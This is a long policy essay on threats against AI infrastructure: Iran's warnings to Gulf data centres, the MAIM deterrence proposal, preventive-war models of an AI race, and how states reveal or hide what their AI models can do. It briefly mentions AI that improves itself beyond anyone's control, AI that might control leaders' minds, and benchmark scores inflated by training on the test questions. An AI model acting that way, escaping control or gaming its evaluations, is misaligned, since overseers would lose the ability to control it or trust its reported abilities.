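The companies disclosed little in public. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI reported good progress. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not reply to Reuters, and SoftBank declined to comment. These answers do not rule out a major redesign, which the companies would have had reason to play down. Discussing one openly would show Iran that its pressure was working and might frighten investors.

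Iran's attacks, rather than its threats, were almost certainly the main cause of the Emirati plans for dispersal. Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours, so the April video cannot have prompted it. Reuters reported the new plans a month before Rezaei's first warning, so neither of his interviews can have caused them. The video may have strengthened the case for dispersal by showing that Iran knew where the campus was.

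The same is true of most of the commercial damage. Meta had paused work on a Gulf internet cable by 17 March, after Iran's first list of technology targets but before the deadline to the companies and the Stargate video, according to Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026). At the end of April, Amazon expected months of disruption, and full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). By September, Amazon had been unable to restore several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. In a notice copied on StatusGator's *Amazon Web Services Region Availability*, Amazon says it cannot recover data that customers stored only in one of the UAE zones.

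The effect of threats on insurance is harder to isolate, because the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the wider fighting broke out. In August, Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were hesitating to go ahead with data centres and that some insurers weren't comfortable with certain risks.

Price changes just after 12 October or 29 November would be a better test, because Rezaei spoke on those dates and no new strike on a data centre had caused alarm. The analysts and journalists who assessed his warnings cite no such change in share prices or premiums. On 30 November, the day after CNN published its interview, Washington announced its chip agreement with Qatar. The two governments must have negotiated it earlier, but the threat did not lead them to delay it. Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million on cables and land links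 in the Middle East by 2030, UA.News reports.

### Could strikes in the Gulf cause a crisis worse than 1929?

Rezaei's prediction rests on the scale of American investment in the region. Press TV puts the American "digital footprint" there at $2 trillion. CNN reports that the six Gulf monarchies have pledged roughly the same sum in AI-related investments with the United States. If the Iranian figure comes from those pledges, it counts unspent money rather than facilities Iran could strike.

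The hardware within reach is worth much less. Stargate UAE costs $30 billion in total. The five largest American technology companies were expected to spend about $764 billion in 2026, so destroying the whole project would erase the equivalent of about two weeks of their spending.

About six analysts consulted by CNN expected serious harm to the region but not to the American economy, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian-language report *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. Jonathan Hjembo of TeleGeography, a telecoms research firm, said the Middle East has 3% of the world's commercial data centres. The six cable systems passing through the Strait of Hormuz carry less than 1% of international bandwidth. Hjembo also argued that the global network has no single point of failure, although TeleGeography's account of events in March shows that several simultaneous failures can defeat a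 backup system.

Mehr News Agency's *Persian Gulf Internet, AI Infrastructures within Iran’s reach* plays up the October warning but concedes that data centres may have spare connections and emergency power, and may be able to move work elsewhere. Mehr is Iranian and gains nothing by making the threat look smaller, which makes the concession somewhat more credible. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) calls the comparison with 1929 unsubstantiated, but it appeared in Dubai's *Gulf News*, and a Gulf newspaper has an interest in playing down the threat.

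The strongest case for Rezaei's view is that the harm would come through the stock market. Technology companies drive much of the growth in American share prices, and investors might sell if a war made them doubt the whole AI boom. But the Gulf sites are a small part of that boom, and companies could build elsewhere. A wider war that disrupted energy, trade and investment together could have serious economic consequences, as Stephen N R grants, but most of that danger would come from oil.

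To deter Washington, however, Iran only has to make the losses from renewed war outweigh the gains, not cause a depression. A loss of tens of billions of dollars might matter if the decision were close. The exaggeration may even hurt Iran, because experts can publicly refute the extreme claim and readers can then dismiss the modest one too.

### When the target is a host state

Iran's threats put the Gulf states in a difficult position because an American decision would trigger the attack. The UAE could do nothing to provoke Iran and still lose its data centres if the United States bombed an Iranian power plant. Masha Kotkin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told CNN that strikes on unfinished data centres would harm the Gulf economies more than the American one and damage the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest.

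The threat can therefore influence Washington only if the host states pass on some of the pressure. Suppose that Washington values renewed war at 5, and that Iran's retaliation against data centres would do 2 units of harm to Washington and 6 to the UAE. Washington would gain 3 overall and go to war, although the two allies together would lose 3. The UAE would give up anything worth less than 6 to prevent the war, and Washington would accept anything worth more than 3 to forgo it. The two could make a deal, perhaps over investment or the use of Emirati bases, if the UAE trusts Washington to keep it.

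Suppose that dispersal and air defences reduce the UAE's loss from 6 to 2. The UAE would then no longer offer Washington enough to persuade it to stop the war. Hardening the campus thus weakens Iran's threat in two ways, by limiting the damage and by giving the UAE less reason to plead for restraint.

The hosts also struggle to reassure Iran. They could try to prove that their data centres do no work for the American armed forces, but RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or where each client's work runs, and that work can move between sites almost without interruption. An inspection would therefore show only what a site was running at the time. ORF Middle East's *The GCC Data Centre Industry* observes that Iran has treated privately run sites as extensions of American or Israeli military infrastructure. RUSI adds that a site with both civilian and military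 users can be a lawful target, but only if the military gain from a strike outweighs the harm to civilians.

The hosts also cannot easily distance themselves from the United States. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made these investments a "loyalty test" for Gulf governments and then gave the sites a military use. Natasha Ahmed of the Atlantic Council thinks the Gulf states will find it hard to reduce their dependence while their computing runs mainly on American technology, according to Tiền Phong's Vietnamese report *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*. The Gulf states' own laws also require sensitive data to stay within national borders, where it is hard to rescue in a crisis. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs suggests keeping copies outside the region under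 the home country's legal control.

The assets are also partly Emirati. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. A strike on Stargate would hit a project of the Emirati ruling family and could push the UAE closer to Washington, whereas Iran wants to separate them. Hjembo expects attacks on local infrastructure to unite the region against the attacker.

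### Threatening to destroy one's own chip plants

Iran threatens to destroy what its adversaries value. In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, the political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own best chip plants, those of TSMC, if China invades.

McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States and Taiwan could be sure of defeating an invasion, so they looked for a way to make even a successful one unattractive. China would capture the island but not its most valuable industry, and Chinese manufacturers would lose a vital supplier during a war. The damage to growth, and perhaps to the Communist Party's standing at home, would last for years. Washington could make this threat without promising to fight a nuclear power.

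Beijing may not believe that Taiwan would destroy its own chip plants. Once Chinese troops had landed, Taiwan would gain little by wrecking its own economy, and its leaders might hope to keep the plants to bargain with. McKinney and Harris recognised that deterrence would fail if Beijing expected Taipei to back down. They suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. This would commit Taiwan more firmly than any speech, but a false alarm or a technical fault could destroy the plants when there was no invasion.

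Critics object that China doesn't want Taiwan for its chips. The Communist Party claimed the island decades before TSMC existed, and a government willing to risk war with the United States over territory might also accept losing some factories. The plants could still have a small influence on China's decision. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state-backed think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, though this was not government policy.

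Others think the threat is unnecessary. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that TSMC could not keep producing without foreign equipment such as ASML's machines, so China would gain nothing by capturing the plants. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made much the same argument on CNN that summer. If they are right, an invasion would stop production whether or not anyone blew up the plants, and Beijing should already expect this. Beijing would learn little from an explicit threat except that the plants could not restart after the war.

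The threat also hurts the countries it is meant to protect. In May 2023 the US congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea of telling Beijing that America would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan, though he later said he was describing a debate, not endorsing the plan. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, replied that blowing up the company's plants would cost the world economy about $2 trillion in the first year. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the island's armed forces would not tolerate such an attack. An ally that talks of bombing Taiwan's main industry may also make people there wonder whether it means to defend them.

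American export controls have since changed how much each side would lose if TSMC's plants were destroyed. Washington now keeps most of TSMC's best AI chips from China and also restricts renting them. American AI companies would therefore suffer more than Chinese ones from the loss of TSMC's most advanced plants. China would still lose many other chips, but each new restriction gives it less reason to fear the plants' destruction.

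Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. This would do far less damage than demolishing a plant and could be reversed, so Beijing has more reason to believe it would happen, but also less to fear from it. The decision might also fall to ASML and the Dutch government rather than Taiwan, and Beijing could press them to leave the machines running.

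## Threats meant to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead

Iran threatened data centres to make war more damaging for the United States, regardless of what the sites were computing. Between the United States and China, AI itself could become the reason for a threat. Either government might warn that it will disable the other's most advanced AI project before the project succeeds. It would do so for fear that the other would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A state with this fear may reject a settlement even if it knows exactly how strong its rival is and how much damage a fight would do.

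### Why a coming shift in power can defeat bargaining

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information cannot explain every war. In 1939 Britain grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, and war became more likely because Britain was unwilling to concede that much. Powell instead emphasises the commitment problem, which arises when a large, rapid shift in power is coming and the rising state cannot bind itself to honour a deal later.

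A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, such as the gains from the world's AI chips. Both value next year's benefit at d times this year's, where d is less than 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. The rising state would win a war this year with probability p1, and a war in any later year with probability p2. Fighting causes the declining state a one-time loss of c.

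The whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − d), so war now gives the declining state (1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c on average. If it waits, the most the rising state can hand over this year is the entire benefit, 1. From next year, the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then. The declining state therefore prefers war now if:

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c]

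Let d be 0.9 and p1 be 0.5, which makes the whole stream worth 10.

| Rising state's later chance of winning (p2) | Declining state's payoff from war now | Its best payoff from waiting | When it prefers war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 − c | 5.05 − 0.9c | Never |
| 0.9 | 5 − c | 1.9 − 0.9c | If c is below 31 |

With a rise to 0.55, the declining state loses 0.45 in later benefits by waiting. The rising state can make up for that by giving away its own half of this year's benefit, worth 0.5. With a rise to 0.9, the declining state loses 3.6 by waiting, more than any single year's benefit can make up for. A promise of generous shares in later years would be enough, but the rising state would have no reason to keep it.

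The limit of 31 is more than three times the value of everything at stake, and it depends on an assumption about the rising state. Once c is above 1, the declining state would do worse by fighting next year than by giving up everything, and the formula assumes the rising state will leave it as badly off as if it had fought. That assumption makes sense only if a dominant rival could do the declining state real harm as well as take its share. If the declining state could always give up everything at stake and lose nothing more, it would fight now only if c were below 4. A believable promise not to abuse a lead would therefore remove much of the motive for war, even if the leader shared nothing.

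The model also assumes that both states know all these numbers and that the shift is certain, permanent and complete within a year. A slower rise would give the rising state more years to compensate its rival. Finally, it assumes that war would settle the dispute permanently, which is doubtful if a strike on an AI project would only delay it.

Powell finds the same problem when states bargain over something that affects their future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Chips also affect future power, because a state that concedes them faces a stronger rival in later bargaining. American chip controls may give Washington less reason for preventive action by slowing China's rise, but they give Beijing more reason for it if they widen the American lead.

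### Could an AI lead be decisive?

The strength of that motive depends largely on p2, the rising state's later chance of winning. Those who expect a decisive advantage think that AI could bring p2 close to 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help build better ones, which speed up the next round of research, and so on. This could lead quickly from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches capable people at most mental tasks, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

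Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of just months could then be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. By one estimate, the best Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, so the United States may already have a lead of that length. Proponents of this view suggest that a superintelligent system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, build a near-perfect missile defence, or use cyberattacks to disable the enemy's ability to retaliate.

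In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon, whose bargaining model shaped much of this field, argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, independently of the others, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13%.

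The target would also respond. It could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or find ways to deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have encouraged Russia to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly concludes that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal would probably leave some warheads usable, potentially dozens.

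Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces protect it from invasion, and the United States has been unable to make it give them up. An AI-driven economic boom would not change this, so p2 might hardly rise where a country's survival is at stake.

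Fearon accepts that AGI could bring smaller advantages. A country that used it first might aim conventional weapons better or temporarily disable an opponent's communications, which could matter in a war over Taiwan. He also offers no rebuttal to the possibility that an AI could control the minds of national leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from the worst problem.

Fearon's case against a successful disarming strike is stronger than the case for one. It also holds if AI progresses rapidly, because he assumes superintelligence from the start and asks what it still couldn't do. However, a government acts on what it believes p2 to be. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research institute, argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Telling a rival that its fear is groundless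 won't help much, because a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage would say the same.

### MAIM as a set of signals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would threaten each other's AI projects out of fear that a rival would gain a decisive lead. They proposed turning these threats into a stable system, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals threaten to disable any project that a state uses to seek AI dominance. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival's project succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

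In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of MAIM and explain how the threat would work. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They argue that a recursion could give one state an overwhelming lead, or produce a system that no state could control. The second danger would give even the developer's allies reason to object.

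Governments would make the threat known by discussing their red lines with one another, tying each one to a specific security interest, and describing escalating responses, from mild interference to severe. If a rival approached a red line, a government would start with mild interference to show that it was alarmed and willing to go further. Interference is more believable than a diplomatic protest because it risks retaliation, but it is also easier to mistake for the start of a larger attack.

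Under MAIM, states should also stay vulnerable to attack. They should avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a race, and put data centres far from towns so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians. A state that leaves its project exposed gives its rivals some evidence that it does not plan to seek a decisive lead. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar bargain in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences.

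A state that stays below the red line also has to believe that its rivals will leave it alone. Those rivals would have to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, although both use the same chips. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect threats alone to be enough indefinitely. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can build an inspection system.

One objection is that the penalty may be too small to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose rivals destroy its project, so it might as well try. If success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 10, the threat deters only if the chance of being stopped is above 90%.

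Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would show hostile intent and justify a harsher response. In the same example, if failure brought the state a further loss of 40, a 65% chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it. But a state that threatens to impose that extra loss is threatening punishment as well as disruption, and must convince a nuclear-armed rival that it would follow through.

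### Can rivals tell when a project crosses the line?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals cannot see enough of each other's AI development for such threats to work reliably. They can observe chips and data centres fairly easily, but not better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. A government that counts chips could miss such a breakthrough, or wrongly treat a large purchase of chips for cloud services as a bid for superintelligence.

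Even a good warning system would produce many false alarms if the dangerous event were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has started a recursion, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real cases but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only 32% of their alarms would be true, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

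Spying to reduce this uncertainty creates another problem, because agents who measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so considers attacking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Governments would worry about hidden projects anyway, as they say, but uncertainty does more harm once states have prepared attacks and threatened to use them. Better information would not always help, because by Powell's argument, a state that became certain its rival was about to gain a decisive lead would have more reason to fight.

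David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most forecasts, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line gives rivals more time to respond, but it also forbids more ordinary research and rests on weaker evidence of danger.

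Critics also complain that the trigger is vague. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already have begun the cycle in which AI improves AI. Companies gradually hand over more of their research to AI, and no single event marks when the people involved stop mattering. Governments might therefore disagree in good faith about whether a project had reached the trigger.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter attacks, because rivals may have had other reasons not to try. A blackout is also unmistakable, whereas automated research looks from outside much like an AI company's ordinary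 business.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests a clearer trigger in Kreps and colleagues' collection. States would first agree on safety and security standards, then set graded penalties for breaking them, with military action only in extreme cases. The target would know what it had done wrong and how to fix it, which makes the threat more like ordinary coercion. But this system needs an agreement that rivals do not yet have, and Brundage sees little appetite for one.

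Developers might also spread their work over many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites each, so rivals already have many places to watch. In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. The UAE is nonetheless considering underground sites for Stargate, so at least one government thinks protection might work.

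### Would a nuclear rival believe the threat?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders who ordered an attack would have to accept an immediate risk of nuclear retaliation to prevent a danger that might never appear. Each side can work this out about the other, so a threat of open attack may sound like a bluff.

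Hendrycks and Khoja think opinion will change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

The Cuban missile crisis is a better precedent for the view that a state would risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a case in which the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a dangerous shift in power. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But in Cuba, the United States had photographs of the missiles and knew what they could do. It could also stop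 at a naval blockade and negotiate the missiles' removal. An algorithm cannot be photographed, and its owner cannot prove that every copy has been deleted.

A threat of limited, deniable interference is more credible than a threat of open war because it risks less. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics of MAIM, object that the target might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it doesn't need to know, since the prospect of disruption makes the project less attractive. Interference can discourage a project in this way without being attributed, but a developer that takes it for an accident or blames the wrong country learns nothing about anyone's red line.

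Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on an AI project: protect it so that attacks fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something better, such as shared technology or more openness. A threat to retaliate works poorly if the defender cannot identify the attacker, so a state that fears covert interference would have to rely more on the other two.

### How long could strikes delay a rival?

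A threat to strike is hard to believe if the strikes would achieve little. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how far destroying chips would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It combines a forecast of world computing capacity with estimates of each country's share. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that export controls will partly cut off its foreign supply. The model also assumes that more chips speed up improvements in software, and that the country under attack keeps racing and rebuilds as fast as it can afford.

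The model covers three levels of attack.

| Scope of the attack | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| Existing chips only, or the supply of new chips only | Little delay from destroying 50–90% of existing chips; cutting supply delays progress nearly ten times as long at best, but mainly if it comes early |
| Existing chips and supply together | A similar maximum delay, but effective until later in development |
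| Both, followed by repeated attacks that destroy 90% of new chips each month | Much the longest delay |

The model suggests that even extensive attacks would gain roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence would gain no more than three years in any scenario.

Destroying existing chips achieves little because the world's stock grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a country lost 90% of its chips today but received every delivery it had planned, a year later it would have 73% of the planned total, putting it only about three months behind schedule.

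The results depend on several assumptions. If the government under attack gave 90% of the surviving chips to its leading laboratory, it would recover nearly all the time lost to a combined attack. After a smaller attack, that laboratory might have more computing power than before. But private investors might stop paying for new data centres after an attack, which would lengthen the delay unless the government stepped in. The low limit on how much delay a late attack can cause also assumes an intelligence explosion, in which software improves so quickly that hardware matters less. If software improved more slowly, losing chips would matter for longer.

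Timing makes threats to attack a rival's chip supply less credible. These attacks cause the longest delay early in a project's development, when there is least evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival already has most of the chips it needs.

The estimates also suggest that an American threat would be more credible than a Chinese one. China would have to hit many more targets, far from its own territory. It still depends heavily on Nvidia's designs, so damage to the American supply would hurt its own AI industry. Washington would also retaliate, which could leave China further behind.

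In the preventive-war model, delaying a rival's rise is worth much less than stopping it permanently. In the example where the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.9, stopping the rise is worth 3.6 to the declining state, while a three-year delay is worth just under 1. If a strike could start a nuclear war, its expected harm to the attacker would almost certainly far outweigh the value of a delay, unless the attacker expected to use the extra time to catch up or to make a lasting agreement, which the attack itself would make harder to reach.

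### How likely is a preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude from three scenarios that war over AGI is improbable in absolute terms. They assume for the sake of argument that technical progress continues, and base their judgement on politics. The limits on what strikes can achieve and the danger of fighting a nuclear power also support their conclusion.

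Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it fades as the technology becomes convincing, so it is a poor source of lasting stability. It also undermines MAIM, because a government that does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to threaten anyone over it.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that the country that is behind will attack the leader. The simple model gives a similar result. Suppose the leader has a 0.9 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.5 once its rival catches up. If either state can always yield and lose nothing more, the leader would fight at any cost below 8, compared with 4 for the follower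 in the earlier example. The leader can accept a higher cost because it is more likely to win, and its AI might also reduce the cost of the war.

If they are right, discussions of MAIM may give too little attention to the state that gets there first. Its rivals would have to worry that it might attack their projects to protect its lead and describe the attack as enforcing a red line. The threat of such attacks, which is meant to prevent a monopoly, could then help that state keep one.

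Some critics would therefore rely less on threats. Under RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Both proposals conflict with MAIM's advice to leave AI projects exposed. Rivals can expect to gain less by attacking a well-protected project early, but they may see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance, depending partly on what they know about the project's AI models.

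## Revealing or hiding what AI models can do

Governments learn about a rival's AI models largely from what the rival chooses to show. A capability that nobody knows about brings no bargaining power, so a government may want others to see what its country's models can do. But revealing a capability can help the rival defend against it or reproduce it.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) examines how states choose between revealing and hiding military capabilities that depend on secrecy. A navy that can track its rival's submarines, for example, might win concessions by proving it, but the rival might respond by building quieter submarines. The paper argues that a long peacetime rivalry gives states more reason to reveal such capabilities, though most earlier scholars held that they have little reason to. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it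 can potentially duplicate that capability and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

Suppose a secret capability would be worth 100 in a war, the chance of war is 10%, and the rival could destroy 60% of the capability's value if it knew about it. Revealing the capability then reduces its expected value by 6, so a government should reveal it only if it expects to gain more than 6 in bargaining. The expected loss would fall to 3 if the government could replace half of what it lost, or if there were an even chance that the rival would work out a defence on its own before any war.

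Both adjustments matter for AI. A model that finds security flaws in software can find more after engineers fix the old ones, so its owner can reveal some as proof of what the model can do. AI leads also tend to be short. If Chinese developers match American models in about half a year, an American secret loses much of its value in that time even if it is kept. But rivals learn from a demonstration that something is possible, which may speed up their own work. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the risk that a revealed technology will spread.

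A government may also reveal a capability to make its rival waste money. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival that only partly understands a new weapon may spend heavily on defending against it. War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft at the end of the Cold War as successful American examples.

### What rivals can observe

A sender could fake some evidence about AI cheaply, while other evidence would cost billions.

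| What a rival can observe | How easily the sender could fake it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction | Very hard, because the buildings are expensive and satellites can see them | What the chips will run |
| Chip purchases | Hard to invent, but middlemen can hide them | Which projects get the chips |
| Benchmark results | Cheap, for example by training a model on the test questions | Whether the skill carries over to real work |
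| Published evaluations | Cheap if developers test their own models, harder if outsiders do | What the testers left out |
| Restricted releases | Hard to fool the partners who use the model, but rivals must rely on the partners' word | How the model would perform in hostile hands |
| Research papers | Risky, because other researchers may fail to reproduce a false result | Which methods the developer kept back |

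The evidence that is hardest to fake reveals the least about what AI models can do. A large data centre, for example, proves only that its owner has computing power. Benchmarks measure a model's ability more directly, but developers can easily inflate the scores.

A developer can settle doubts about a model's abilities by letting anyone use it, because rivals can then run their own tests, as American and British agencies did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Publishing the weights is more convincing, but it also gives rivals the capability. Hiding a model is easier than faking one, because a developer only has to delay its release. A country's best public model is therefore a minimum estimate of what the country has.

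Claims about cost are also easy to make, and outsiders can dispute what they cover but cannot audit it. DeepSeek reported that training one of its models had cost $5.6 million, which suggested that Chinese developers could do without most of the chips Washington was withholding. In September 2026, US security agencies objected that this figure left out the true cost of data that DeepSeek had extracted from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

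Evidence can be most believable when nobody meant it as a signal. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. They were writing for other researchers and had no reason to exaggerate their use of American models to influence Washington.

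### Companies as senders

Companies produce most of this evidence, and they usually have customers and investors in mind. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, examines how governments and companies could use costly signals to make their intentions in AI clearer. It applies the four kinds of cost in Quek's scheme:

| Kind of cost | CSET's examples for AI |
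|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Models whose workings people can interpret more easily |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a loss if it backs down, which covers tied-hands signals but not sunk-cost signals. Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. A promise to test models ties a company's hands only if outsiders can discover that it skipped the tests and someone then penalizes it.

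CSET's most useful idea is multivalent signalling, which means sending more than one signal at once. If a government promises restraint and its leading companies independently adopt the same limits, the promise and the companies' actions make each other more credible. If the government and the companies contradict each other, the rival has to guess which to believe. CSET therefore advises governments to consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability. It also recommends that officials practise with costly signals in war games and discuss them with allies and competitors, so that each side learns how the other interprets them.

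American companies have sent Beijing contradictory messages about chips. Nvidia lobbied to sell them to China. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, urged tighter export controls, saying Chinese rivals were closing the gap by copying (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions, so neither position reliably indicates what Washington intended.

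A company can also send a signal without meaning to. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) takes from evolutionary game theory the idea that a signal's meaning depends on how a community uses it, not only on what its sender meant. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers read the work of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as an expression of American state power. Such readers may treat a scientific result as news about the military balance, even if no American official was involved.

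### Was the Mythos release a signal between states?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so a rival who watched only public releases would not have known about it during that time.

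Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Engineers had already repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, so the descriptions gave attackers little they could use.

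For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match. Anthropic could then prove that it had known about a flaw in April, without telling attackers what it was in the meantime.

This method avoids part of Green and Long's trade-off, but it suits a company that wants to repair flaws better than a government that wants to exploit them. A hash proves nothing until its author reveals the document, and once a flaw is public, software makers can fix it. An intelligence agency would therefore have to give up each flaw to prove it had known about it. This would be worthwhile only if the agency could easily find more flaws. Even then, a hash would not show whether a model or a person had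 found the flaw.

In the same announcement, Anthropic mentioned attacks by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, said it was still talking with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, and said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". No evidence shows that Anthropic or the US government meant the release as a signal to a rival state, or that any government interpreted it as one, although a suspicious reader in Beijing could take these statements as a warning. Anthropic addressed the announcement to software companies and network defenders, and made no demand of any country.

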